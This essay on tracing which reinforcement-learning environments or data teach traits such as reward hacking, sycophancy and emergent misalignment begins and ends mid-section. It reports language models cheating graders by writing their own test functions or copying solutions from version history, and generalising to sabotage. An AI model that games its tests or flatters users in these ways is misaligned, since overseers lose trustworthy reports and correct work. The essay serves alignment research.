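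A short delay may not matter to the final model. If the exploit takes over at update 43 instead of update 27, a run of 3,000 updates will probably end in the same place. But an exploit's advantage shrinks as the model gets better at solving tasks honestly, so an exploit that the model discovers late may never spread. In that case, removing one rollout either changes almost nothing or prevents nearly the whole trait, depending on chance, and an influence estimate that averages the two outcomes would describe neither.

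Experiments on language models fit parts of this account. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran GRPO 325 times on coding problems with small Qwen3 models. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a testing function without showing it, so a model could pass by writing its own easy version. They defined the onset of cheating as the first update in which at least half of the rollouts cheated.

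The onset of cheating varied considerably between runs with identical settings. The median onset of five runs differed by about 24% on average from the median of five other runs of the same recipe. Cheating could start earlier with more rollouts per prompt, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the better chance of finding a rare cheat. They also found that cheating began earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orders. They suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few honest solutions are left to compete with the cheats.

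In their results, however, a model that cheated more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. A fuller account than this example would have to include how strongly training on one prompt changes the model's behavior on others.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that includes these links. It ignores the model's parameters and tracks only the chance that each prompt leads to a correct answer, a cheat or something else. At each simulated update, it resamples outcomes from those chances and adjusts the chances according to the rewards. They fitted it to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset for eight unseen recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 11%.

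An investigator could simulate a run with and without a suspect environment many times using very little compute. But the simulator would first need reference runs on the same tasks. Deng and colleagues also tested it on whole training recipes, which differ far more than two runs that differ by a single rollout.

### A test on language models

Liu and colleagues leave open when the sampling effect becomes dominant. An experiment on a small language model could answer this for rare behaviors. The researchers would take a coding environment with a known loophole and use different amounts of fine-tuning to create models that exploit it in 0.1%, 1% and 10% of rollouts. They would train each model until it earned its first reward from the exploit, then save the model, the optimizer's state and the current batch. From there, each run would continue in three ways:

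1. Train normally and save every rollout.
2. Remove the rewarded exploit and train on the rollouts saved from the normal continuation.
3. Remove the rewarded exploit and let the model write new rollouts.

The difference between the second and third continuations is the sampling effect. Measuring the exploit's rate after 1, 10, 50 and 200 updates would show whether the effect fades or compounds. The researchers could also calculate RL-IF scores with and without the sampling term and check which version better predicts the third continuation.

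A researcher attributing behavior under GRPO would have to decide what removing a rollout means. If the exploit was the only success in its group of 16, removing it and recalculating the advantages leaves 15 tied failures, which contribute nothing to the update. RL-IF instead reduces the weight of that one sample and leaves the other advantages unchanged, so the 15 failures would still affect the update, each with an advantage of −0.26. Recalculating the advantages is closer to what training would have done without the exploit.

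In the tripling example, the number of updates between the removal and the exploit taking over has a standard deviation of about 5 in normal training and 17 after resampling. Detecting the 16-update delay would take about 10 runs per continuation, or 90 runs for all three starting rates. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours for 325 runs, or 28 per run. At that rate, the whole experiment would take roughly 2,500 GPU-hours. Real runs may vary more than the example, so 10 runs per continuation is probably a minimum.

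If the second and third continuations still match after 200 updates at a starting rate of 0.1%, developers can reasonably ignore the sampling effect, at least for models of this size. If the gap widens as the starting rate falls, scores that ignore resampling will tend to miss the rollouts that started a behavior. Developers would then do better to search the reward records for the earliest rewarded examples and retrain from a checkpoint before them. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with every rollout from the flawed environment removed, in a run that includes other environments with similar loopholes, because replay is most likely to wrongly rule out the flawed environment as a cause in such a run.

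## Screening rollouts with activation directions

Scoring rollouts using only the model's activations is faster than using gradient methods, which need a backward pass for every item they score. Many traits correspond to a direction in these activations, so an investigator can score a rollout by how far its activations lie along that direction, then rank environments by their rollouts' scores.

### Finding a direction

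Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced by Chen, Arditi and colleagues in 2025, are directions for character traits such as malice and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one. The investigator writes instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it, then collects the model's answers to the same questions under both. Another model discards answers that are incoherent or don't match their instructions. For each remaining answer, the investigator averages the activations at one layer over all the answer's tokens. The direction is

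v = average activation of answers with the trait − average activation of answers without it

The main alternative is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate the two sets of activations and use its weights as the direction. A mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, such as length or tone, while a probe can give little weight to differences that don't help it classify.

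A direction that separates two sets of answers may still have little effect on behavior. Investigators check by steering, or adding the direction to the activations while the model writes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy directions this way in three open models. On 20 test prompts, adding the direction raised SmolLM3's average sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, but Olmo 3's only from 27.2 to 28.0. Subtracting it lowered Olmo 3's score by 11 points, so the direction had some effect.

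Steering also doesn't show what else the direction picks up. The training datasets that scored highest on these sycophancy directions often contained words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", and the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. An environment with cheerful rollouts might therefore rank high without teaching sycophancy.

### Scoring rollouts and ranking environments

To score a text, the investigator averages its activations over the tokens the assistant wrote and takes the dot product with the direction, scaled to length 1. The result is the text's projection. It needs a baseline, because features such as chat formatting shift the projections of many texts at once. For supervised fine-tuning data, the persona vector method uses the model's own answer to the same prompt:

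score = v · (activation of the training answer − activation of the model's own answer)

If the model would have written something equally sycophantic anyway, the score is near zero.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score is a rough approximation of an influence function whose target is the activation along v. The approximation drops the Hessian and ignores how a parameter change caused by one text affects the activations on another. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 142 seconds. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

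This baseline doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the training text already is the model's own answer and the difference would average about zero. A better comparison is with the other rollouts in the same group. The investigator can multiply each rollout's projection pᵢ by its advantage Aᵢ and add the results:

push toward the trait = sum of Aᵢ × pᵢ

This weighted sum is the sum of advantages from the reward records, except that a continuous score replaces the yes-or-no label. Yang and colleagues used a similar measure for preference data, subtracting the rejected answer's projection from the preferred answer's. Nobody appears to have published a screen of reinforcement learning rollouts that uses the weighted sum.

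To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose the trait is sycophancy and two environments each supply 1,000 rollouts in groups of four. Environment A simulates customer service, and every reply is slightly obliging. Environment B asks for code reviews. Most are neutral, but 20, each in a different group, lavishly praise faulty code.

| Measure | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
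| Projections, after subtracting a baseline | All 0.4 | 980 at 0, 20 at 6 |
| Average projection | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Share of rollouts above 3 | 0% | 2% |
| Weighted sum, if each lavish review is its group's only success | 0 | +208 |
| Weighted sum, if each lavish review is its group's only failure | 0 | −208 |

A ranks first by average and B by share of extreme rollouts. The average works better for a trait that appears weakly in many rollouts, and the share of extremes for one that appears strongly in a few. Neither measure shows whether the grader rewarded the praise. In B, a lone success in a group of four has an advantage of 1.73, so it adds 1.73 × 6 ≈ 10.4 to the sum. Twenty such groups add 208. If the grader penalizes the praise, the sum has the opposite sign and B teaches the model not to flatter, even though both measures are unchanged.

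The two rankings in Yang and colleagues' results disagree. They compared supervised fine-tuning data with preference data, and counted an example as extreme if it was in the top 2.5% of all the training data they sampled for that model.

| Model | Data | Average projection | Share of extreme examples | Relative number of examples seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Supervised | 0.052 | 6.2% | 17 |
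| Olmo 3 | Preference | 0.066 | 5.5% | 1 |
| SmolLM3 | Supervised | 0.025 | 3.2% | 43 |
| SmolLM3 | Preference | 0.025 | 6.8% | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | Supervised | 0.014 | 3.4% | 7 |
| Tülu 3 | Preference | 0.001 | 3.0% | 1 |

For Olmo 3, preference data is more sycophantic on average, but supervised data has a larger share of the extreme examples. Yang and colleagues give more weight to volume and conclude that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy from supervised data. This assumes that an example has about the same effect on the model in either stage. They did not test that assumption by removing data and retraining.

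Their screen also left out reinforcement learning. The models' developers release the prompts and rewards from that stage but not the rollouts, so there was no text to score. In one of their tests, Olmo 3's rate of agreeing with users' stated opinions rose most during this stage, by 11.7 percentage points, compared with 8.0 during supervised fine-tuning and 2.2 during preference training.

### Rankings that retraining confirmed

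Kowal and colleagues tested persona vectors on supervised fine-tuning data. They mixed equal amounts of good and bad examples, including wrong medical advice and insecure code, then trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the examples with the highest projection scores and retraining reduced the unwanted trait. For medical advice and misaligned opinions, projection scores reduced malice more than influence functions did.

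They also scored a public collection of human-written conversations using only the projection of each answer, without the baseline. A model trained on the 5% with the lowest malice scores followed instructions as well as one trained on the whole collection, and it scored 0.8 out of 100 for malice, compared with 2.3 for the other model. The difference is small in absolute terms, but this data is closer to what developers use.

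Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, extended the approach to preference data. Olmo 2 7B had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction. For example, its rate of compliance with a request to write false information about a competitor rose from 0% to 95% when the prompt added a 50-word limit.

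They found 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. For each prompt, they ran both answers through the pre-DPO model and subtracted the activations of the refusal from those of the harmful answer. They averaged these differences to get the direction. They then computed the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the direction.

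Removing the top 30,000 pairs cut the harmful response rate by 63%, more than removing pairs ranked by a gradient method or a language model judge. Both of those methods did better at the smallest removal sizes. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the top pairs cut the rate by 78%. Many of these pairs had a harmful answer marked as preferred and a refusal marked as rejected.

Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the sources of their data, which is the closest published equivalent to ranking environments. The sources were the 20 language models that wrote the answers, ranked by the percentage of each model's preferred answers that fell among the top 3,000 pairs. Removing every pair that involved the four worst models cut the harmful response rate by 84%. If the 20 models contributed equally, this removed about 37% of the data, compared with 8% for the top 30,000 pairs, so the larger reduction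 may partly come from removing more data. Each of the four scoring methods they tried picked a different set of four models, which suggests that source rankings can depend heavily on the scoring method.

There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that mean-difference directions easily detect reward hacking, and that directions from coding environments also help reduce it in natural-language tasks. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could also make reasoning models broadly misaligned. An internal "toxic persona" feature sometimes signaled misalignment before it appeared in the models' sampled answers. These results suggest that directions can detect behavior learned through reinforcement learning, but neither paper tests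 whether a direction can identify the environment that taught it.

### Text that shows a trait without teaching it

A high projection means that a text produces activations similar to those associated with the trait. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether models also learn the trait from such texts. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful advice in narrow subjects, which made the models misbehave on unrelated questions. They then identified internal features that grew stronger with fine-tuning and could cause the misbehavior when used for steering, and ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated these features. The top documents included stories about villains and accounts of domination.

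Fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for a feature strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases. But fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from top documents for three of the features, with the human writing kept, caused little misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

When GPT-4o mini used the same documents as inspiration for new question-and-answer pairs, the rate reached 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model, so the subject of the documents mattered, but so did the format or the machine-written style. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and the team added documents instead of removing them. The team describes the link to pretraining as correlational because the models' pretraining data is not public.

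Texts that all show the trait can also differ in how much they teach it to the model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made it give misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate. Removing the 20% with the highest gradient-based influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Each figure comes from 12 training runs. The classifier did not use activation directions, but any score for how strongly a text shows a trait could also fail to identify the most influential texts.

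The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, because an environment can penalize the behavior it elicits. An environment designed to discourage sycophancy would contain many sycophantic rollouts early in training, and could rank first by both average projection and share of extreme projections. Removing it would probably make the trait more common. Weighting each rollout's projection by its advantage avoids this mistake.

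### Clean-looking data that teaches a trait

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank and colleagues measured how often Olmo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although the preference pairs used for training contained no clear examples of this behavior. The preferred answers agreed with the user's position in 5.9% of cases and the rejected answers in 6.4%.

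The sycophancy came from the models that wrote the answers. In the part of the data with the largest effect, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic on the same test. Training with the labels reversed lowered the sycophancy rate to 0.6%.

Removing the 60,000 pairs that Goodfire's method ranked highest did not reduce sycophancy. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect, which implies that developers could discard over 70% of the data without reducing the effect.

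Yang and colleagues found that DPO had a much smaller effect on the same model, raising the rate at which it abandoned correct answers from 60.5% to 63.8%. They used four rebuttals of increasing strength, while Blank and colleagues mostly used a single short objection. The model may already have given way to strong pressure before DPO, leaving little room for an increase. If so, a direction based on one kind of sycophancy may miss data that teaches another.

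A signal too weak to identify individual rollouts might still show up in an environment's average. Suppose projections have a standard deviation of 1 and one environment raises them by 0.05. No single rollout would stand out, but the average of 10,000 independent rollouts has a standard error of only 0.01. Blank and colleagues did not test ranking environments by their average projection. Such a ranking would also pick up harmless differences in style, so its results would need to be confirmed by retraining.

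The same difficulty affects supervised data, as it did when Google DeepMind's filters failed on Gemini. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most behaviors, removing the 10% or 25% of examples that a probe ranked highest worked no better than removing examples at random. Refusal was the clear exception. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the model's use of bold, and training on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviors.

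Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned a general assistant character, which almost any fine-tuning data could bring out. When they mixed harmful financial advice into harmless conversations, their probe cut misaligned answers from 18.7% to 2.7%. The failures therefore probably happened because the cause was spread widely through the data.

Projections also become less reliable when the training tasks are unlike the situations where the trait appears. Kowal and colleagues found that wrong solutions to school mathematics problems could make a model more malicious, but the simplest projection score sometimes missed these solutions entirely. A coding environment that teaches a model to be dishonest in conversation would pose the same problem.

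### Directions that shift during training

A direction extracted from one checkpoint may fit another poorly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits through Olmo 3's pretraining. The earliest usable directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, although they could still steer the finished model. Reinforcement learning probably changes a model less than pretraining does, but a shift in the direction could still distort comparisons between rollouts from early and late in a run. Such a shift is one source of the transmission term in the Price equation.

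The simplest remedy is to score every rollout with the same frozen model. Goodfire used the model from just before DPO, and retraining supported the resulting ranking. However, a model from before the trait appeared may not represent it well, and a model from afterwards may respond to many texts in ways it has just learned. Yang and colleagues repeated their analysis with the original pretrained models and reached the same overall conclusions. An investigator could score the rollouts with checkpoints from before and after the trait appeared, and treat an environment as a strong suspect only if it ranks high with both.

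Investigators should also hold the text fixed when testing whether a model has changed how it internally represents a behavior. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes probes that track reasoning about rewards and exploits during reinforcement learning. The researchers gave every checkpoint the same tasks and solutions to assess. If each checkpoint had assessed its own solutions, the probes might have detected only whichever exploit the model was using at the time.

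### Traits that nobody has named

Investigators need examples of a trait to build a direction for it. The unlabeled activation differences that Minder and colleagues used can suggest the subject of narrow training, but they weaken when training is more varied.

For a random sample of user prompts, Xiao and Aranguri computed how the activations of Olmo 2's answers differed before and after DPO. They compared these differences with those of random training pairs and grouped similar ones together. The groups corresponded to changes in formatting, longer greetings and greater compliance with harmful requests. Two of the groups about harmful requests favored opposite behaviors, with the preferred answers complying in one and refusing in the other.

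Developers could adapt this to reinforcement learning by multiplying each rollout's activations by its advantage and averaging the results within each environment. That would give a direction for whatever the environment's grader favored, without anyone naming a trait first. They could then steer the model along each direction and read its outputs.

This would work best for traits that appear often. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that their groups alone would have revealed the effect of formatting instructions on the model's responses to harmful requests. Few prompts in a random sample combine a harmful request with a formatting instruction, and the model still refused the same requests when they came without the instruction.

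## Behaviors that no single environment explains

Retraining without each environment in turn works best when each environment contributes to the trait separately and the contributions add up. As in the group-testing examples, two environments can substitute for each other, so that removing either one leaves the trait in place and neither appears responsible. Two environments can also produce the trait only in combination, so that removing either one eliminates it and each appears fully responsible.

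### When leave-one-out effects do not add up

Suppose a model shows a trait on 80% of test prompts after training on both environments A and B, and on 0% after training on neither. At least three patterns fit these results.

| Training data | Either teaches it | It takes both | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A only | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| B only | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| A and B | 80% | 80% | 80% |
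| Leave-one-out effect of A | 0 points | 80 points | 40 points |
| Leave-one-out effect of B | 0 points | 80 points | 40 points |

If either environment alone is enough to teach the trait (redundancy), both leave-one-out effects are zero. If it takes both (synergy), each effect is the full 80 points, and they sum to 160. For example, A might reward a model for exploring the whole file system, which is harmless by itself, while B leaves its answers in a folder that only an exploring model would open. The leave-one-out effects add up to the real change only when each environment adds the same amount with or without the other.

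### Dividing the blame with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Wang and colleagues used to score training examples within one run, always divides up the whole change. Start with no environments, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the trait's rate rises as each one joins. An environment's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

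Here v(S) is the trait's rate after training on the environments in S, and n is the number of environments. The fraction is the share of orderings of the environments (there are only two when n = 2) in which exactly the members of S come before i.

| Order | Either teaches it | It takes both |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A adds 80, B adds 0 | A adds 0, B adds 80 |
| B, then A | B adds 80, A adds 0 | B adds 0, A adds 80 |
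| Shapley value | 40 each | 40 each |

*Compositional RL* (2026) uses the Shapley value to score language models that work in teams, and lists the four axioms that together uniquely determine it. Two of them are enough for this example. The shares must add up to the total, and interchangeable members must get equal credit, so each member must get 40 points in both patterns.

That answer hides what a developer needs to know for a repair. If either environment teaches the trait, the developer has to fix both, and if it takes both, fixing one is enough. An interaction term separates the patterns:

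interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

It is −80 if either environment teaches the trait, +80 if it takes both, and 0 if each adds half.

*CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) calculated Shapley values and interaction terms for four parts of a search agent's work, which are easier to recombine than environments. The parts were reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing queries and giving the final answer. Either the model from before reinforcement learning or the one from after it could do each part, which made 16 combinations and required no retraining. In one Llama model, using the trained version only for the decisions lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and using it only for the reasoning raised accuracy by 0.1. Using it for both raised accuracy by 8.8 points more than the sum of those effects. The decisions still had a Shapley value of +5.8 points,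 which doesn't show that they lowered accuracy on their own.

Shapley values also depend on how developers divide training into environments. Suppose A and B can each teach the trait alone, and B's supplier splits B into two environments that can each do the same. Three interchangeable environments now share the 80 points equally, so splitting B raises the supplier's share from 40 to about 53.

Exact Shapley values require a result for every combination of environments, which is 2ᴺ results for N environments. Sampling L orders of the environments instead takes L(N + 1) results, according to *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of robot control. For 147 environments, a single order would take 148 training runs. The random subsets used for regression make better use of each run. Environment A's average effect in them depends on p, the probability of including each other environment, and averaging that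 effect over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives exactly the Shapley value. Random halves fix p at one half, which gives the same value for two environments. But if any one of three environments is enough to produce the trait, random halves credit each with a quarter of the trait's rate instead of a third.

### Cheating that leads to broader misbehavior

Training in an environment that rewards one behavior can also teach the model others. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns a narrow kind of misbehavior, such as writing insecure code, tends to misbehave in unrelated situations too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking, or cheating a grader, in its own production coding environments can lead to emergent misalignment. The researchers told a model about certain cheats, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning it on invented documents, and then trained it on tasks where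 the cheats worked.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists the behaviors that appeared later, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious goals. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., OpenAI, 2026) reports that these behaviors began at about the same point in training as the cheating. The same paper reports that a form of inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training to misbehave, reduced the broader misalignment. If so, the same loophole can have different effects depending on how the prompt presents the cheating.

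Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with two Olmo 3 models and two gpt-oss models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used programming problems with three loopholes. Their control runs used the same problems and training method but disabled the loopholes, so a difference between the two sets of runs is due to the loopholes rather than practice at coding.

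When the models knew about the cheats only from some 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither gpt-oss model did. When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. So the loopholes and documents were not enough to teach the gpt-oss models to cheat, and a removal experiment would have shown that their cheating depended on the prompt as well as the environment.

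Broader misalignment was less consistent. After training with the documents, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had average misalignment scores of 6.3% and 5.7% in two runs, significantly above its control. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher, at 12.8% and 10.0%, but its control had also become more misaligned. Much of the increase in both models came from one test about framing a colleague, on which the smaller model scored 65% in one run and 39% in the other.

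The documents alone raised the misalignment scores of the larger Olmo model and the larger gpt-oss model before any reinforcement learning, so part of these models' misalignment did not come from any environment. Anthropic had found no such effect.

The cause in these experiments is better described as a reward for cheating, given to a model that already knew how to cheat, than as a particular environment. Any set of programming problems with the same loopholes might have had the same effect, and the control removed the loopholes but kept every problem. Khalifa also found that models that had learned to cheat on number puzzles went on to cheat on two coding benchmarks, though less often on the harder one, so where a model cheats is weak evidence of where it learned to.

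### Rewards that look harmless

Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) studied harmless rewards as a source of misalignment in *Reinforcement learning amplifies emergent misalignment from harmless rewards*. According to the summary in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward-driven misalignment carries over to open-weight models once a short stage of supervised fine-tuning overcomes a cold-start problem. If the fine-tuning is necessary, removing either it or the reinforcement learning would prevent the misalignment, so a test that removes one stage at a time would attribute all of the misalignment to each. An investigator who read only the grader's instructions might find nothing wrong.

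Similar effects occur in supervised fine-tuning. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and an open Qwen model on unpopular tastes in subjects such as art and music, and both became misaligned. A matching control dataset of popular tastes showed that the effect came from the tastes being unpopular. No single example was obviously harmful. Owain Evans, who worked on the study of conditional misalignment, argued in an interview with Qureshi that models can combine harmless clues with knowledge from pretraining to infer a much broader character.

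The starting model is therefore part of the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave in only one narrow setting, but that general misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable. Training produces general misalignment unless an extra penalty steers the model to the narrow kind. An environment that rewards bad advice on one subject may produce broad misbehavior for the same reason.

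The effect of the starting model also varies between environments. When OpenAI rewarded inaccurate answers in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, models without safety training became much more misaligned than those with it. Across 11 models and three environments, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) finds that safety training helps or hurts depending on how the environment works. The result of testing an environment on one model may therefore not hold for another.

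### The same change from different data

The clearest evidence of redundancy comes from an attempt to improve a model. In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a reinforcement learning mix with conversations that rewarded 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one trained with the same amount of computation on the standard mix, then varied the contents of that 5%.

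| Conversations in the 5% | What the grader rewarded | Result compared with the standard mix |
|---|---|---|
| 12 subject areas | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 evaluations |
| Health only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health |
| No health or science | Beneficial traits | Better on health and mental health evaluations |
| 12 subject areas | General helpfulness | No significant improvement on any of 10 evaluations |

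The health-only model cheated less on impossible coding tasks, although none of the added conversations were about code. Its score for avoiding such cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

If the health conversations count as one environment and the others as a second, either is enough to improve the model, so removing one would make that one look unimportant. The test is not exact, because the remaining conversations always filled the whole 5%. In the full mix, health was one of 12 subjects, and its smaller share might have improved the model less.

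The helpfulness run is the most useful for attribution because it used the same conversations and changed only the reward, and the improvement disappeared. The cause was therefore the grader that rewards beneficial traits, and the comparison with the standard mix gives the leave-one-out effect of everything that used that grader. Sorting the same data by subject would not have identified the cause.

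The paper's error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs. Scores on many of the evaluations are probably correlated, so one lucky run could improve dozens of them. Luck is less likely here because all three models trained for beneficial traits improved. Some of the improvement reflects greater caution, since refusals on the alignment evaluations rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. But on prompts that neither model refused, the model trained for beneficial traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

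### Environments that interfere with each other

Research on capabilities offers direct evidence that environments interact. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 environments in which a model acts on what it sees in images, and chose 30 that together covered 72 core abilities. Their selection rule penalized environments that resembled or conflicted with ones already chosen. Two environments conflicted if their gradients had negative cosine similarity. All the training runs below had the same compute budget.

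The scores are for a 4-billion-parameter model on held-out environments.

| Training environments | Number | Single-turn score | Multi-turn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All | 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Random choice | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Selected without the conflict penalty | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Selected without the similarity penalty | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 |
| Selected with both penalties | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

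Training on all 200 environments made the model worse at multi-turn tasks. Training on the selected 30 improved it on both kinds of task, and most of the multi-turn gain depended on avoiding conflict between environments. The paper gives one score per variant, and each environment got less training in the larger sets, so the differences in score may partly reflect the amount of training per environment, or chance.

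Zhu and colleagues also compared the image tasks with text versions that kept the same logic. Training on a mix of environments instead of each one separately lowered the average score by 10.7% with images and 1.3% with text. How much environments interfere therefore depends on more than the logic of the tasks.

The same could happen with unwanted traits. One environment's updates can suppress a trait that other environments reinforce. If developers then drop the suppressing environment, the trait may appear even though they added nothing new, and a search for the environment that taught it would miss the removal that let it appear.

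### A shared flaw or no culprit

One view is that some behaviors, such as broad dishonesty, come from the small effects of many environments and from tendencies the model already had, so eliminating them would require removing a large part of the training. The competing view is that many environments share one cause, such as a grader that tolerates a shortcut, and that investigators miss it because they sort environments by name or supplier.

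The same flaws turn up in unrelated environments and evaluations. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models copying existing solutions from a project's version history or leftover copies of the code, in two training environments and two evaluations. Zarov and colleagues found the published fix in the version history of one public collection of coding tasks, and reference solutions on a separate branch in another. They grouped the problems in their audit by mechanism instead of by environment, which keeps these cases together even though they came from different suppliers.

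A repeated flaw may also do more damage than scattered mistakes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) summarizes research on grader errors. In a simple model, a grader that errs at random still teaches the right behavior if it passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. Consistent errors, however, can stall training or make it collapse.

However, a flaw shared by many environments does not always teach the model a habit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on faulty test suites with training on repaired ones. About 9% of the rollouts that earned a reward from the faulty tests should have failed, and close to half of that undeserved reward went to programs that were verifiably wrong. The paper attributes this to selection rather than learning, which suggests that the tests passed mistakes the model was already making and did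 not teach it to make more. Evidence that starting models influence behavior, and that sycophancy is spread across preference data, also suggests that some traits have no single source. Even so, Blank and colleagues traced that sycophancy to the models that wrote the answers, so a cause can be spread over thousands of examples and still be simple to describe.

Developers can test whether a shared flaw caused a behavior by repairing it in every environment at once. Suppose the 60 environments that leaked answers in the run by Zarov and colleagues came from 12 suppliers, five from each. Removing one environment leaves 59 leaks, and removing one supplier leaves 55. If a handful of leaks is enough to teach the behavior, neither removal will prevent it. Repairing all 60 would prevent it if the leaks caused it. Deleting all 60 would be a poorer test because it removes 41% of the environments, so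 developers would need to compare it with deleting 60 environments that do not leak.

The repairs have to be nearly perfect. If each of the 60 repairs independently has a 5% chance of failing, three leaks will remain on average, and the chance that none remains is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. So if the trait survives the repairs, that is weak evidence against a shared flaw until developers have checked the new rollouts for leaks. They should also choose the groups before retraining, because 147 environments share so many features that some grouping will match the trait by chance.

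A model may also switch to a different shortcut. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three leading models, prompted to cheat, found exploits in 409 of 1,860 tasks. Many tasks had several, so blocking one could leave others open. If cheating continues after developers repair the leaks, they can widen the group to include every environment that rewards unfinished work. A wider group makes the repair more likely to succeed but the diagnosis less specific. If the group grows to cover most of the training mix, the two views differ little in practice.

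## Testing attribution methods against planted causes

Attribution methods produce a ranking even when they have not found the cause of a behavior. Investigators can usually check the top-ranked environment only by retraining the model, which the methods are meant to avoid. Researchers therefore test the methods on planted causes. They teach a model a behavior with training data they have marked in advance, then check whether a method identifies that data.

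The most detailed test of this kind for reinforcement learning is BehaviorTrace, which Nautiyal released in October 2026. Most of the gradient methods' apparent success on this test was unrelated to the behavior they were supposed to trace.

### A nonsense word with a known source

Nautiyal planted the habit of answering "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" through a short round of supervised fine-tuning on ten examples, followed by 1,000 steps of GRPO in groups of four rollouts. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus of 8 reward points by containing "QZXBT". An attribution method should identify the rollouts that earned this bonus.

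Nautiyal's removal experiment had already shown that the bonus could teach the trait. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the trait's rate by 0.15 to 0.35, while removing random rollouts had no effect. But those runs used an earlier version of the setup, in which the bonus lasted throughout training. Nautiyal did not repeat the removal with the bonus limited to the first 200 steps, and some of the trait's strength came from the fine-tuning. So although it is certain which rollouts earned the bonus, they are only probably the ones that contributed most to the trait.

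### Ranking by gradient size

Nautiyal first scored the methods by precision. If 1,000 rollouts earned the bonus, for example, a ranking's precision is the share of its top 1,000 that earned it. About 9% of all rollouts earned the bonus, because half of the rollouts in a fifth of the training were eligible and nearly all of those contained the word, so a random ranking has a precision of about 0.09.

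| How the rollouts were ranked | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
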